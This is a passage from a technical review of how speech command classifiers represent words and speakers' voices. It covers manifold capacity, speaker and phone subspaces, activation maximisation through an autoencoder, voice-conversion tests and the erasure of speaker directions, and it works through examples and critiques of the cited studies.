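Radius and dimension are two of the three properties of the groups that largely determine capacity. The radius, R, is the size of a group relative to the distance of its centre from the overall average. A word's radius is large if speakers' versions of it differ a lot. The dimension, D, is roughly the number of directions in which those versions differ. Both are calculated from the parts of a group that determine where a separating boundary can go, so clips far from any boundary have little effect on them.

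For ball-shaped groups whose centres are unrelated, the theory gives a formula that simplifies, when R√D is above about 1.5, to

capacity ≈ (1 + R²) / (1 + R²D)

| Radius | Dimension | Capacity | Features needed for 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.18 | 275 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.36 | 140 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.33 | 150 |

Halving either the radius or the dimension nearly halves the number of features needed. A network can therefore make words easier to separate by pulling different speakers' versions of a word closer together or by confining their differences to fewer directions.

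Centre correlation measures how similar the directions of the groups' centres are. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) computes it as the average absolute cosine between pairs of centres. According to *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022), correlated centres have the same effect as pushing the groups closer together, which lowers capacity, while variation along similar directions has the same effect as shrinking the groups' radii. Word groups could benefit from this second effect if a change of voice shifts every word in a similar way.

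### Networks trained on words and on speakers

In *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2020) measured capacity for both words and speakers. Their main model, a convolutional network, resembles a command classifier with a very large vocabulary. It takes two seconds of continuous speech and identifies the middle word from 793 options. They also trained the same design to identify the speaker from 433 options. The error rate was 22.7 per cent for test words and 1 per cent for speakers.

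The training data came from 230,357 clips of read news and spoken Wikipedia articles. Every word had at least 50 speakers, and no speaker supplied more than a quarter of a word's clips. This limits the correlation between speaker and word, but it could still be strong. If a speaker supplied a quarter of one word's clips and an average share of the other words' clips, about 0.2 per cent, their voice would be more than 100 times as common in clips of that word as in the others.

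For the word groups, Stephenson and colleagues took 50 words, each said by 50 speakers, from recordings held out of training. For the speaker groups, they took 50 speakers, each saying 50 different words. They repeated the analysis on Deep Speech 2, a recogniser that transcribes speech letter by letter, with 20 clips per group. For comparison, they measured both networks with random weights.

In the word network, word capacity rose through the layers and jumped in the last one, while the radius, dimension and centre correlation all fell. In a network with random weights, the words did not become easier to separate. In the last layers of the speaker network, they were even harder to separate than in the random network. Word capacity therefore depends on the training task, not just on the sound or the network's design. Shuffling the word labels among the clips lowered capacity to near its minimum,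 as expected.

Deep Speech 2 separated words less well, with a capacity of about 1.4 times the floor, or 0.14, using features from the whole two seconds. At the best single moment, close to the word, capacity reached 3.6 times the floor, so 50 words would need about 140 features instead of 360. Including features from the silence around a command might similarly make a command classifier's words look less separable than they are.

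Speaker capacity, by contrast, fell steadily from layer to layer in the word network and ended lower than in the same network with random weights. In Deep Speech 2, it stayed level or rose slightly in the early convolutional layers and dropped only in the second half of the network. In the speaker network, it rose in the later layers. A network trained on both tasks separated both word and speaker groups, but much less well than the networks trained on a single task. The paper plots the speaker results without giving numerical values.

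Speaker capacity can fall without any loss of speaker information, although Stephenson and colleagues describe its fall as such a loss. Each speaker group contains 50 different words, so a network that spreads the words out also spreads out every speaker group. In the four-clip layer, multiplying every x by ten makes the words easier to separate. The share of random directions that separate the speakers then falls from 80 to 19 per cent, even though y hasn't changed and a probe can still identify the speaker perfectly.

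The measurements fit this explanation. The radius of the speaker groups stayed the same after training, and their capacity fell because their dimension rose. Still, speakers probably became harder to identify from Deep Speech 2's activations, because a linear classifier's accuracy on held-out clips followed the same trend as capacity. The classifier trained on only about 16 of each speaker's 20 clips, so a probe with more data might have done better.

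Researchers have since used manifold capacity to study the visual and auditory cortex, image networks and, more recently, language models, as *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. No study appears to have used it on a small command classifier. One obstacle is that the theory assumes very many groups. Even the newer version in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) starts from infinitely many, so an estimate for ten commands would be rough. Recent work on speech has used other measures. For example, *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) computes how strongly each layer's vectors correlate with labels for speech sounds, words and speakers.

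### Directions for speakers and for speech sounds

Capacity does not measure where the differences between speakers lie relative to the differences between words. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (Liu, Tang and Goldwater, 2023) examines this for phones, the speech sounds that make up words, in three self-supervised models. All three were trained to predict the next moments of a recording from what came before.

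They first averaged all of each speaker's vectors to get one centroid for each of the 40 speakers, then used PCA on these centroids to find the directions in which speakers differ most. They did the same for 39 phones and computed the absolute cosine between each speaker direction and each phone direction. A value of 0 means the two directions are orthogonal, and 1 means they coincide.

In the largest model, the top 20 speaker directions had an average cosine of 0.13 (about 83 degrees) with the closest phone direction, and the highest was 0.26 (about 75 degrees). Liu and colleagues conclude that the model keeps speaker and phone information nearly orthogonal.

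However, random directions are also nearly orthogonal in a space with 512 dimensions. The closest of 39 random directions would have an average cosine of about 0.11, so 0.13 is close to what unrelated directions would produce. A comparison with untrained networks is more informative. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* found that the two main speaker and phone directions were strongly aligned in an untrained version of the same model, so training evidently removed this alignment.

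The same paper also replaces the table of cosines with a single number, because the table gives minor directions as much weight as major ones. To compute this number, it removes the speaker directions one at a time, largest first, and tracks how much of the variation between phone centroids remains. All six trained models kept most of that variation. Across layers and models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.54 with phone probe accuracy. A measure of how evenly the phone centroids spread out in different directions had a correlation of 0.94, so the arrangement of the phones may matter more than their angle to the speaker directions.

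Liu and colleagues also tested what happens without the speaker directions. For a vector z and a speaker direction v of length 1, the formula

z′ = z − (z · v)v

removes the part of z that lies along v. After they had removed all 40 directions from the largest model, the error rate of a speaker probe rose from 0.45 to 82.30 per cent, while that of a phone probe barely changed, from 25.18 to 25.37 per cent. Guessing among 40 speakers would be wrong 97.5 per cent of the time, so some speaker information remained.

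The words "stop" and "pots" contain the same phones in a different order, so the phones alone don't identify the word. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) extends the idea to sequences, with separate directions for the previous, current and next phone. If a command classifier's vectors work this way, averaging them over time could preserve some of the order of the sounds.

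### How a command readout could ignore the voice

Suppose that a clip's vector is the sum of an overall average, an offset for the word and an offset for the voice. Let d be the output layer's "yes" weights minus its "no" weights. Then

score("yes") − score("no") = d · (word offset) + d · (voice offset) + constant

If the voice offsets are orthogonal to the word offsets, d can lie entirely along the word directions. The voice term is then zero for every speaker, and the classifier separates the words just as well without it.

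Orthogonal word and speaker axes allow a network to classify commands without using the voice, but they don't guarantee that it will. In the four-clip layer, the two axes are exactly orthogonal, yet one of the two networks still uses the voice. Training on correlated voices and commands would encourage this.

A readout can ignore the voice even if the word and voice directions aren't orthogonal. Suppose the words differ along (1, 0) and the voices along (1, 1), at an angle of 45 degrees. Then d = (1, −1) still distinguishes the words, and its dot product with the voice direction is zero. However, the score gap becomes more sensitive to noise, because d also gives weight to the second coordinate, which doesn't help tell the words apart.

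A fixed offset also captures only part of the difference between two voices. In *LinearVC*, Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) converted one person's speech into another's voice by changing its WavLM vectors and turning the result back into sound. They measured how often an automatic speaker verifier confused the converted speech with real recordings of the target speaker, on a scale where 50 per cent means that it can't tell them apart. Adding a fixed offset to every vector scored 7.7 per cent, rotating or reflecting the vectors scored 27.7 per cent, and an unrestricted linear change scored 31.8 per cent. The words stayed intelligible in every case.

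For a command classifier, an offset along d pushes all of a speaker's clips towards "yes" or towards "no", as a learned correlation between voice and command would. A rotation can instead shrink the gap between that speaker's "yes" and "no", which makes both words harder to recognise without favouring either. Comparing centroids averaged over all of a speaker's words can miss the rotation.

### Centroids from unbalanced clips

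*Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* found that phone and speaker directions were largely orthogonal in models pre-trained on four languages and tested on five. In Thai, Vietnamese and Mandarin, a syllable's pitch pattern, or tone, distinguishes words. Tones and phones were least orthogonal in Thai recordings, where particular tones and phones occur together most often, and most orthogonal in Mandarin, where they occur together least often. These results support the idea that two kinds of information become orthogonal when they vary independently in speech.

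This suggests that speaker and word directions might be aligned in a command classifier trained on data where voices and commands are correlated. However, orthogonality varied more with the language of the test recordings than with the language of pre-training, so the choice of clips used to compute the centroids also matters.

The 18-and-2 table from the first section shows how much an uneven split of words between speakers can matter. If its 40 clips have the same four vectors as the four-clip example, speaker A's centroid is (0.1, 0) and speaker B's is (0.9, 3), so the speaker direction is (0.8, 3). The centroids for "yes" and "no" are (0, 0.3) and (1, 2.7), so the word direction is (1, 2.4). The cosine between the two directions is 0.99, although the layer's word and speaker axes are orthogonal. Averaging the clips for each combination of speaker and word, then weighting the combinations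 equally in the centroids, avoids this problem. Herron and colleagues' comparison of directions for speaker traits with directions for individual speakers needs the same care if people with different traits said different things.

### Speaker directions for new voices

Forty speakers may be too few to find directions that work for everyone else. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, tested this on the 768-number vectors from a late layer of HuBERT. They found the speaker directions with LEACE, a method that removes all linearly readable information about a label from the data used to fit it. They then trained and tested new probes on 40 other speakers:

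| Speakers used to find the directions | Directions removed | Speaker probe accuracy (%) | Phone probe error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.9 | 12.2 |
| 40 | 40 | 54.4 | 12.5 |
| 1,172 | 40 | 39.7 | 12.4 |
| 1,172 | 200 | 15.4 | 13.2 |
| 1,172 | 500 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 3.7 | 36.6 |

When the removed directions came from the same 40 speakers as the probes, speaker accuracy fell to 2.7 per cent, no better than always naming the most common speaker. For new speakers, a probe still scored well above that level, even after the removal of 200 directions derived from 1,172 training speakers. Removing nearly all the speaker information made the phones much harder to identify.

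Naowarat and colleagues also found that speaker directions can contain phonetic information. A probe identified the phone 61 per cent of the time from the 40 directions that Liu and colleagues' centroid method produced, and 58 per cent of the time from 40 random directions, so phonetic information seems to be spread across much of the layer. Near-orthogonal centroids therefore don't mean that the speaker directions lack phonetic information.

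Finding what speakers have in common seems to require fewer voices. In *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization*, Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map that estimates the content of speech from WavLM vectors without being given the speaker's identity. Its error on held-out data levelled off at around 50 training speakers. However, WavLM had already been trained on a great deal of speech, unlike a command classifier trained from scratch.

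Capacity and orthogonality both describe groups of clips, so neither can explain a particular mistake. A classifier may misclassify one person's "no" because of noise from a passing car, even if its word groups separate well and its speaker directions are orthogonal to them. Results from one network also don't carry over to another. Stephenson and colleagues' word network was trained on hundreds of speakers, but a small classifier trained on a dozen voices benefits more from speaker-specific rules, so its speaker groups might remain easy to separate up to the last layer.

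## Moving recordings through latent space with activation maximisation

Explaining a single mistake requires a method that starts from a single clip. Activation maximisation does this by changing the clip in small steps until the classifier gives it a chosen label, and the changes may reveal what was wrong with the original. In 2019, Soomro and colleagues used it to investigate whether speakers' voices caused a command classifier's errors. Theirs seems to be the only published attempt to do this on Speech Commands.

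### Climbing towards a word

Training adjusts a network's weights and leaves the recordings alone. Activation maximisation freezes the weights and adjusts the input x:

x(n+1) = x(n) + α∇h(x(n))

Here h is the output to increase, such as the score for "yes". The gradient ∇h gives how quickly h rises with each number in the input, and α sets the size of the step. The researcher repeats the step until h stops rising or passes a threshold. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, credits the method to Erhan, Bengio and others. Starting from random noise produces an example of what the classifier labels "yes", while starting from a real clip shows what would have to change for it to get that label.

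The result needn't sound like speech. A spectrogram of the size described in the first section has 6,272 cells. Suppose changing any one cell by one unit changes the "yes" score by only 0.02. Changing every cell by 0.05, in whichever direction raises the score, then adds 6,272 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 6.3. That multiplies the odds of "yes" over a word with an unchanged score by more than 500, although it adds only a faint speckle to the spectrogram. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) lists extreme pixels and fine repeating patterns among the unnatural features that can produce high activations in images. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for unnatural inputs from h.

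Real audio classifiers can be about this sensitive. Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, ranked the frequencies in each recording by how much the classifier's answer depended on them, then altered the highest-ranked ones. Altering one frequency out of about 240,000 changed the answer 58 per cent of the time, and altering five changed it 78 per cent of the time. Their eight models classified music by genre or singing by emotion, so the rates for speech command classifiers may differ.

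In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found a similar mismatch between networks and listeners. They adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same activations as a real clip at one stage of a word-recognition network. When they matched a late stage, the network still recognised the word out of 793 options, but the result sounded like noise to people, who could rarely identify the word. Across many networks and stages, most of the sounds that people failed to recognise were also unrecognisable to other networks. A second classifier can therefore serve as a rough substitute for a panel of listeners.

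### Searching through a decoder

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, kept the search among natural-looking images by using a second network that had learned to turn input codes into realistic images. They changed the input code rather than the pixels.

Soomro and colleagues did the same for speech with an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a spectrogram into a shorter latent code z, and its decoder G rebuilds the spectrogram from z. After training the autoencoder on Speech Commands, they connected the decoder to the command classifier and updated the code:

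z(n+1) = z(n) + α∇h(G(z(n)))

The gradient passes back through the classifier to the spectrogram and then through the decoder to the code z, while both networks stay frozen. A single spectrogram cell can no longer change by itself, because each number in z controls a pattern that the decoder learned from recordings.

The disadvantage is that the output now reflects the decoder as well as the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much this matters by training image classifiers on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. They altered the images by rearranging their quarters, swapping their colour channels or blurring them. The same decoder then generated rearranged, wrongly coloured or blurry images for those classes, so its output still showed what the classifiers had learned.

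Soomro and colleagues don't report a comparable test for speech. To run one, a researcher could train a command classifier on data in which low voices mostly say "no", then measure the pitch of the "no" clips that the method generates from noise. If these clips were no lower than the "yes" clips, the method would have missed the planted confound. The decoder should be trained on balanced data, because otherwise the decoder itself might link low voices with "no".

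Nguyen and colleagues also penalised large codes and limited each entry to a range typical of real images, which made the results much more realistic. Soomro and colleagues mention no such limits. Their code layer has no activation function, so nothing in its design stops the codes from moving far outside the range the decoder was trained on.

### Generated commands and their ratings

The classifier was a standard convolutional network that took mel spectrograms of all 35 words as input. After 50 passes through the training data, it correctly classified 82.75 per cent of test clips. Soomro and colleagues don't specify whether the test speakers also appeared in the training data. They trained a second classifier to the same specifications to check whether a network that wasn't used to generate the commands would also recognise them.

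For each word, activation maximisation started from 10,000 random spectrograms and 10,000 random codes, or 350,000 of each in total. Paid listeners rated some of the results from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent").

| | Changing the spectrogram directly | Changing the code |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier gives the target word | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| Second classifier gives the target word | 7.6% | 67.5% |
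| Words with an average rating above 1.5, starting from noise | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
| Average rating, starting from real clips | 3.58 | 2.97 |

The paper defines success as both classifiers predicting the target word, but the 96.8 and 92.1 per cent figures are for the first classifier alone. By the paper's definition, success is at most 7.6 per cent without the decoder and 67.5 per cent with it. Random guessing among 35 words would be right 2.9 per cent of the time, so most of the changes made without the decoder exploited quirks of one network. Results with the decoder varied widely by word, and the second classifier classified many of the generated examples of "up", "tree" and "go" as other commands.

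Agreement between the two classifiers doesn't rule out a speaker confound. If they trained on the same recordings, as the phrase "the exact same specifications" suggests, they would probably learn the same correlation between voice and command. Both could then label an example "no" because of its low voice.

For the ratings, Soomro and colleagues turned the spectrograms into sound with WaveNet, a neural network that generates audio. Five people rated each clip. The paper reports 650 clips, but its total of 3,150 ratings implies 630. WaveNet limited even untouched recordings to a rating of about 4.0. For clips generated from noise, 1.5 is a low bar, because a rating of 1 meant no trace of speech and speech should be audible only at 2 or above.

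The decoder did worse when the starting point was a real clip. Soomro and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, which smooths every spectrogram it processes. Direct changes leave most of the original recording intact, so they score well even when the changes mean nothing to a listener.

The listeners saw the target word before rating each clip, and they heard only clips on which the maximisation had worked. Their ratings therefore measure clarity, not whether listeners could recognise the word unprompted, as those in Feather and colleagues' study had to do. The listeners also did not judge whose voice it was. That would have been difficult anyway, because this WaveNet was trained on LJSpeech, a corpus of one woman reading aloud, and may reproduce other voices poorly.

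### The speaker diagnosis

Soomro and colleagues then investigated why the classifier got 17.25 per cent of test clips wrong. They encoded test clips into latent codes, moved each code towards the clip's true command, and plotted the codes with t-SNE. They coloured one version of the plot by command and the other by speaker, and circled the misclassified clips.

In the version coloured by command, one whole cluster moves out of a crowded region, and elsewhere individual points shift slightly so that two commands no longer overlap. Most clips that were already well grouped hardly move. In the version coloured by speaker, Soomro and colleagues make two observations:

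- Clips from the same speaker move apart.
- Clips of the same command move in the same direction, whoever is speaking.

They point out one speaker's clip of command number 23, which moves to join another speaker's clip of the same command. They conclude from this that speaker variation "had a strong role in the misclassification", and suggest adjusting the classifier with the patterns that the maximisation revealed.

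### A classifier that ignores the voice would do the same

The two observations don't support this conclusion, because the procedure would produce both of them in a classifier that doesn't use the voice. The four clips from the section on plotting show this if we treat x and y as the latent code, where x differs between the words and y between the voices. One network computes the gap between its "yes" and "no" scores as 5 − 10x, which doesn't depend on the voice. The other computes it as 5 − 10x − 4y and misclassifies speaker B's "yes" as "no".

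| | Ignores the voice | Misled by the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which both speakers' "yes" clips move | (−10, 0) | (−10, −4) |
| Direction in which both speakers' "no" clips move | (10, 0) | (10, 4) |
| Score gap for speaker B's "yes" before moving | 5 (correct) | −7 (wrong) |

In both networks, the two speakers' "yes" clips move in the same direction, and each speaker's "yes" and "no" move apart. Real networks aren't linear, so the directions will vary from clip to clip, but the procedure still moves every clip towards its own word because it optimises for a shared direction for each command. A "yes" that the network misclassified because of noise from a passing car would also move towards the other "yes" clips.

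The maximisation leaves well-grouped clips in place, which Soomro and colleagues call "remarkably efficient". This may also have a purely mathematical cause. They don't specify whether h is a raw score or a softmax probability. If h is a probability p, then with two commands its gradient equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two commands' scores. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so clips that the classifier already labels correctly with high confidence will barely move.

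Another problem is that the plotted codes come from the autoencoder, not the classifier. The autoencoder has to rebuild the whole spectrogram, including the voice, so it may place two people's "yes" clips far apart even if the classifier treats them identically. *Learning Latent Representations for Speech Generation and Transformation* (2017) found nearly orthogonal directions for six speakers and ten phones in the latent codes of a speech autoencoder, with no command classifier involved. If Soomro and colleagues' codes have a similar structure, moving a clip's code in much the same direction for every speaker can change the word and keep the voice. The consistent movement in their figure could therefore come partly from the autoencoder.

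The autoencoder's smoothing may have caused some of the errors that the movement corrected. If the classifier labels the original clip correctly but mislabels the rebuilt one, moving the code corrects an error that the autoencoder introduced. Running the classifier on the rebuilt clips before any movement would show how often this happens, but Soomro and colleagues don't report doing so.

The figure does support the narrower claim that some misclassified clips had codes close to those of other commands, and that the maximisation could separate them. The clip of command 23 also suggests that the autoencoder had placed two speakers' versions of one word apart. But the figure does not show that such differences caused the errors, since correctly classified clips from different speakers may start just as far apart. Soomro and colleagues report no cluster scores or per-speaker error rates, and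 they have no voice-matched control, such as a comparison between correctly and incorrectly classified clips of the same word in similar voices. The t-SNE projection can also distort distances and directions in the plot.

Even solid evidence that speaker variation caused errors wouldn't establish a confound in the strict sense used in the first section. That would require knowing which wrong commands the classifier predicted for each speaker, which the study doesn't report.

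### Measuring the movement speaker by speaker

Researchers could use the same procedure to test the conclusion by measuring how far each misclassified clip has to move. They would encode the clip, move its code until the true command has the highest score, and record the distance from start to finish. They should calculate this distance from the full latent code, not from a plot, after dividing each entry by its standard deviation so that no entry dominates because of its scale.

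In the four-clip example, speaker B's "yes" has to move 7 / √(10² + 4²), or about 0.65, before the second network stops classifying it as "no", while the other three clips don't have to move at all. If voices cause errors in a real classifier, clips from some speakers should consistently have to move farther than clips from others.

Some speakers will have larger average distances by chance. Shuffling can account for this, as it can for individual speakers' error rates. One shuffles the speaker labels among clips of the same command and recomputes each speaker's average distance. If the real averages vary more than those in at least 950 of 999 shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation.

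A classifier with an error rate of 17.25 per cent would misclassify about 1,900 of the roughly 11,000 official test clips. That is about seven errors per speaker if the test set has a tenth of the corpus's speakers, which is probably enough for a useful comparison. The best recent classifiers make fewer than one error per speaker. For these, researchers could also measure how far each correctly classified clip can move towards its nearest competitor before the answer changes, and count that distance as negative.

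Averaging these signed distances over all of a speaker's words could hide a confound completely. In the second network, speaker B's "yes" is misclassified with a margin of −7 points, but B's "no" is classified correctly with a margin of 17, so the average is 5. Speaker A's two clips each have a margin of 5, so the speakers look equally easy to classify. Speakers therefore have to be compared separately on each command, with a check for whether a speaker's errors favour the same wrong answer.

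For linear networks like these two, the distance is the shortfall in the score divided by a constant, so the scores alone would give the same ranking. But moving the code lets researchers decode the result and measure what changed. The second network moves speaker B's "yes" by (−0.60, −0.24), which changes the voice as well as the word, while the first network never changes y. If corrected clips of "yes" consistently had a higher pitch than the originals, that would suggest the classifier associates high voices with "yes". The decoder might have learned that association instead, so this check also works best with an autoencoder trained on balanced voices.

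A pattern in generated examples still needs testing on real recordings. Nguyen and colleagues did this with a network that classifies videos of human activities. The videos they generated jumped from frame to frame, which suggested that the network did not use frame order. When they shuffled the frames of a real video, the network's output hardly changed.

### Generated explanations since 2019

No one seems to have repeated the speaker diagnosis on a newer command classifier. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) points out that most methods for explaining audio classifiers still highlight parts of the input, such as regions of a spectrogram, and don't directly explain what the latent representations encode.

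Activation maximisation has given readable results for the early layers of a speech recogniser. *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (2020) generated an input to maximise the activation of the five second-layer neurons that responded most to the vowel in "cat". This input had high energy around 700 and 1,900 hertz, which matches that vowel's usual resonances. A shorter vocal tract would raise both frequencies, so inputs generated this way might reveal whether neurons respond more strongly to certain voices. However, the paper left out some other visualisations because unnatural ones are hard to interpret.

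In image research, diffusion models have become the standard way to keep generated examples realistic, according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026). A diffusion model turns noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps, and a classifier's gradient can steer each step towards a chosen class. The aim is a counterfactual, a version of the input changed just enough to get a different answer from the classifier. Activation maximisation uses the same kind of gradient.

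Greater realism doesn't make it easier to trace a change to its cause. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a change may reflect the classifier, the generator's learned representation of a normal image, or an artefact of the search. Soomro and colleagues' results could come from the same three sources. The medical paper avoids the second by not using a generator. It builds its counterfactuals from the parts of an image that its causal analysis identifies as important to the classifier.

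For audio, *Audio explanation synthesis with generative foundation models* (2025) comes closest to command recognition. It identifies the most important features in the latent space of a large pre-trained audio model and generates sound that emphasises them. The paper reports tests on keyword spotting and emotion recognition. A listener could check the explanations of "no" for a particular kind of voice, but would then have to show that the voice changes the classifier's answer.

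*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) compared methods that identify which moments of a recording matter to a classifier. The best were close to perfect on some tasks, and the paper used such explanations to uncover spurious correlations in an emotion dataset. These methods are probably less suited to finding a speaker confound, because a voice is present throughout a word.

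An explanation is easier to judge when the right answer is known. *A Data-Driven Diffusion-based Approach for Audio Deepfake Explanations* (Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) paired real recordings with artificial versions of the same speech and used the differences to train a diffusion model to locate the signs of a fake. A command corpus with a planted link between voice and word would allow a similar check.

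The 2019 study lacked a voice-matched control, but emotion recognition has a precedent for one. *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (2021) used a voice conversion network to change the emotion in a recording while aiming to keep the words and the speaker's identity. The same approach applied to speech commands would turn a person's "no" into "yes" in the same voice. If listeners heard a clear "yes" in every converted recording, but the classifier labelled most of them "yes" and the low-voiced ones "no", the low voices would be a likely cause of the errors.

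## Changing the voice or removing speaker information

A researcher can test whether the voice affects a command classifier's output by changing the voice, keeping the word the same and running the classifier again. If nothing else about the recording has changed, any difference in the output must come from the voice. Plots and probes can't show whether the voice affects the output because they only describe vectors the network has already computed. In the four-clip example, moving speaker B's clips to speaker A's position changes the scores only in the network that uses the voice.

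Researchers can change the voice in the recording, using voice conversion or synthetic speech. They can instead remove speaker information from one of the network's layers.

### Swapping voices

Voice conversion software takes a recording and a sample of another person's speech and produces the same words in that person's voice. To check a command classifier, one would convert each test clip to several voices, run every version through the frozen classifier and compare the predictions.

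Conversion can also blur a consonant, remove background noise or add a faint buzz. To measure how much these side effects matter, each clip should go through the converter a second time with its own speaker as the target. If 6 per cent of the classifier's answers change with a new voice and 4 per cent change with the original one, the side effects probably cause most of the changes. Listeners who don't know the intended word should check that it is still audible. The target samples should also come from similar microphones and rooms, because a converter may copy the sound of the room along with the voice.

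Counting changed answers can miss a confound in clear recordings. In the odds example from the first section, the misleading voice changed the answer only when the speech was unclear. But the voice lowered the gap between the two scores by log 9, or about 2.2, whether or not the speech was clear, so recording the scores as well as the answers is better.

The scores also help to distinguish a learned correlation from a voice that is simply hard to classify. Here are two invented results for clips converted to a low voice:

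| Score gap, "yes" minus "no" | Original voice | Low voice, linked to "no" in training | Low voice, hard to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of "yes" | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Clip of "no" | −5 | −9 | −1 |

A link between low voices and "no" lowers the gaps for both "yes" and "no" clips by 4. A voice that is hard to classify moves both gaps closer to zero, so the average change is zero. Testing only "yes" clips would give the same result in both cases.

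Converted speech might also be a remedy, like the synthetic voices described in the first section. *Voice Conversion Can Improve ASR in Very Low-Resource Settings* (2021) used converted speech as extra training data for transcription. The converter was trained only on English but also worked on other languages. With very little training data, converted speech helped more in those languages than SpecAugment, a standard method that masks parts of the spectrogram. The improvement may come from the greater variety of voices, so it doesn't show that conversion removes a confound.

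### The Identity Sensitivity Score

Speaker confounding is also a concern for audio deepfake detectors, which classify speech as real or synthetic. Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, propose an Identity Sensitivity Score for individual recordings. It starts with ℓ(A), the detector's log odds that recording A is fake, and adds a term for each of ten reference speakers:

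p(A, Sᵢ) = σ(ℓ(A) + 5 × cos(A, Sᵢ))

The function σ turns log odds into a probability, and cos(A, Sᵢ) is the similarity between the voice in A and speaker Sᵢ's voice, as measured by a separate speaker recognition network. The Identity Sensitivity Score is the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles of the ten probabilities.

Dar and Ross tested two detectors, AASIST and RawNet2. They interpret a high score as a sign that the detector's answer is sensitive to who is speaking. With AASIST, the median score was 0.107 for misclassified recordings and 0.004 for correctly classified ones, a ratio of 29. With RawNet2, the ratio was 52.

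The formula can't measure how much a detector relies on the voice, because the detector never processes a different voice and contributes only ℓ(A), its ordinary output. Two detectors that give a recording the same probability therefore get the same Identity Sensitivity Score, even if one relies entirely on the voice and the other doesn't use it.

The score mostly reflects how uncertain the detector is. Suppose the 25th and 75th percentiles of the similarities are 0 and 0.1, and add 0 and 0.5 to the log odds. A recording with log odds of 0 then gets a score of 0.122, while one with log odds of −5 gets 0.004. The ratio is about 28, close to the one for AASIST, and would be the same for a detector that ignored the voice. Dar and Ross acknowledge the link with uncertainty but argue that the score adds information about identity. It does predict AASIST's errors slightly better than the detector's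 confidence does, but the extra information describes the voice rather than how the detector uses it. In pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, the wrong one had the higher score 95.4 per cent of the time, compared with 93.6 per cent for confidence alone.

In a follow-up test, Dar and Ross converted real recordings to random target voices. For each detector, they used 500 recordings that it had classified correctly, half with the highest scores and half with the lowest. AASIST's probability of "fake" changed by an average of 0.107 in the high-scoring half and 0.006 in the low-scoring half, a ratio of about 19.

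Uncertainty could explain this result too. Raising the log odds by 1 changes the probability by 0.23 if they start at −1 but by only 0.011 if they start at −5, so the effect is about 20 times as large for the recording the classifier is less certain about. Adding noise to the recordings might produce a similar ratio. Comparing the changes in log odds would avoid this problem.

Conversion also makes a real recording synthetic, so a good deepfake detector should change its answer even if it ignores the speaker. Dar and Ross don't report converting recordings to their own speakers' voices, which would help separate the effect of changing the speaker from the effect of making the recording synthetic. The problem is less severe for a command classifier, because a converted "yes" should still get the answer "yes".

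### Erasing speaker directions

To test the role of speaker information inside a network, one can remove it from a layer's vectors. Given k speaker directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other, the earlier projection formula becomes

z′ = z − (z · v₁)v₁ − … − (z · vₖ)vₖ

The later layers then process z′ with their weights frozen. Retraining the output layer on z′ would instead test whether enough information remains to recognise the words.

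Accuracy alone can be misleading when speaker information is removed. In the earlier example, the classifier responds only to the speaker's sex. Erasing that information lowers its accuracy from 90 to 50 per cent on test data with the same correlation between sex and command. On balanced test data, its accuracy stays at 50 per cent, although half of its answers change.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed information. The formula moves every vector to zero along each speaker direction, which may be far from where real clips lie. Another option is to move every vector to the average position. In the four-clip network that is misled by the voice, this choice matters a lot:

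| Position on the voice axis | Gaps for the two "yes" clips | Gaps for the two "no" clips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 and −7 | −5 and −17 | 75% |
| Set to zero | 5 and 5 | −5 and −5 | 100% |
| Set to the average | −1 and −1 | −11 and −11 | 50% |

Erasing speaker information raises accuracy in one case and lowers it in the other. In both, the difference between the speakers' scores disappears, which shows that the network was using the voice. Comparing different speakers' scores for the same word is therefore more reliable than using accuracy alone.

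Removing any information may damage a network, so the test also needs a control that removes something else. *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Model Based on Interpretability* (2025) found that layers 18 and 19 of a large HuBERT model collapsed under any modification, while layers 21 to 23 kept working with added noise. If erasing speaker information at such a fragile layer lowered a command classifier's accuracy, the drop would not show that the classifier relied on the voice.

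The usual control is to remove the same number of random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. But 40 random directions in a 512-dimensional layer contain on average 8 per cent of the vectors' variation, and 40 speaker directions may contain much more. Removing the speaker directions could therefore do more damage simply because it removes more variation. A stricter control is to shuffle the speaker labels among clips of the same word, find "speaker" directions from the shuffled labels, and remove those. It also helps to measure how much variation each removal takes away.

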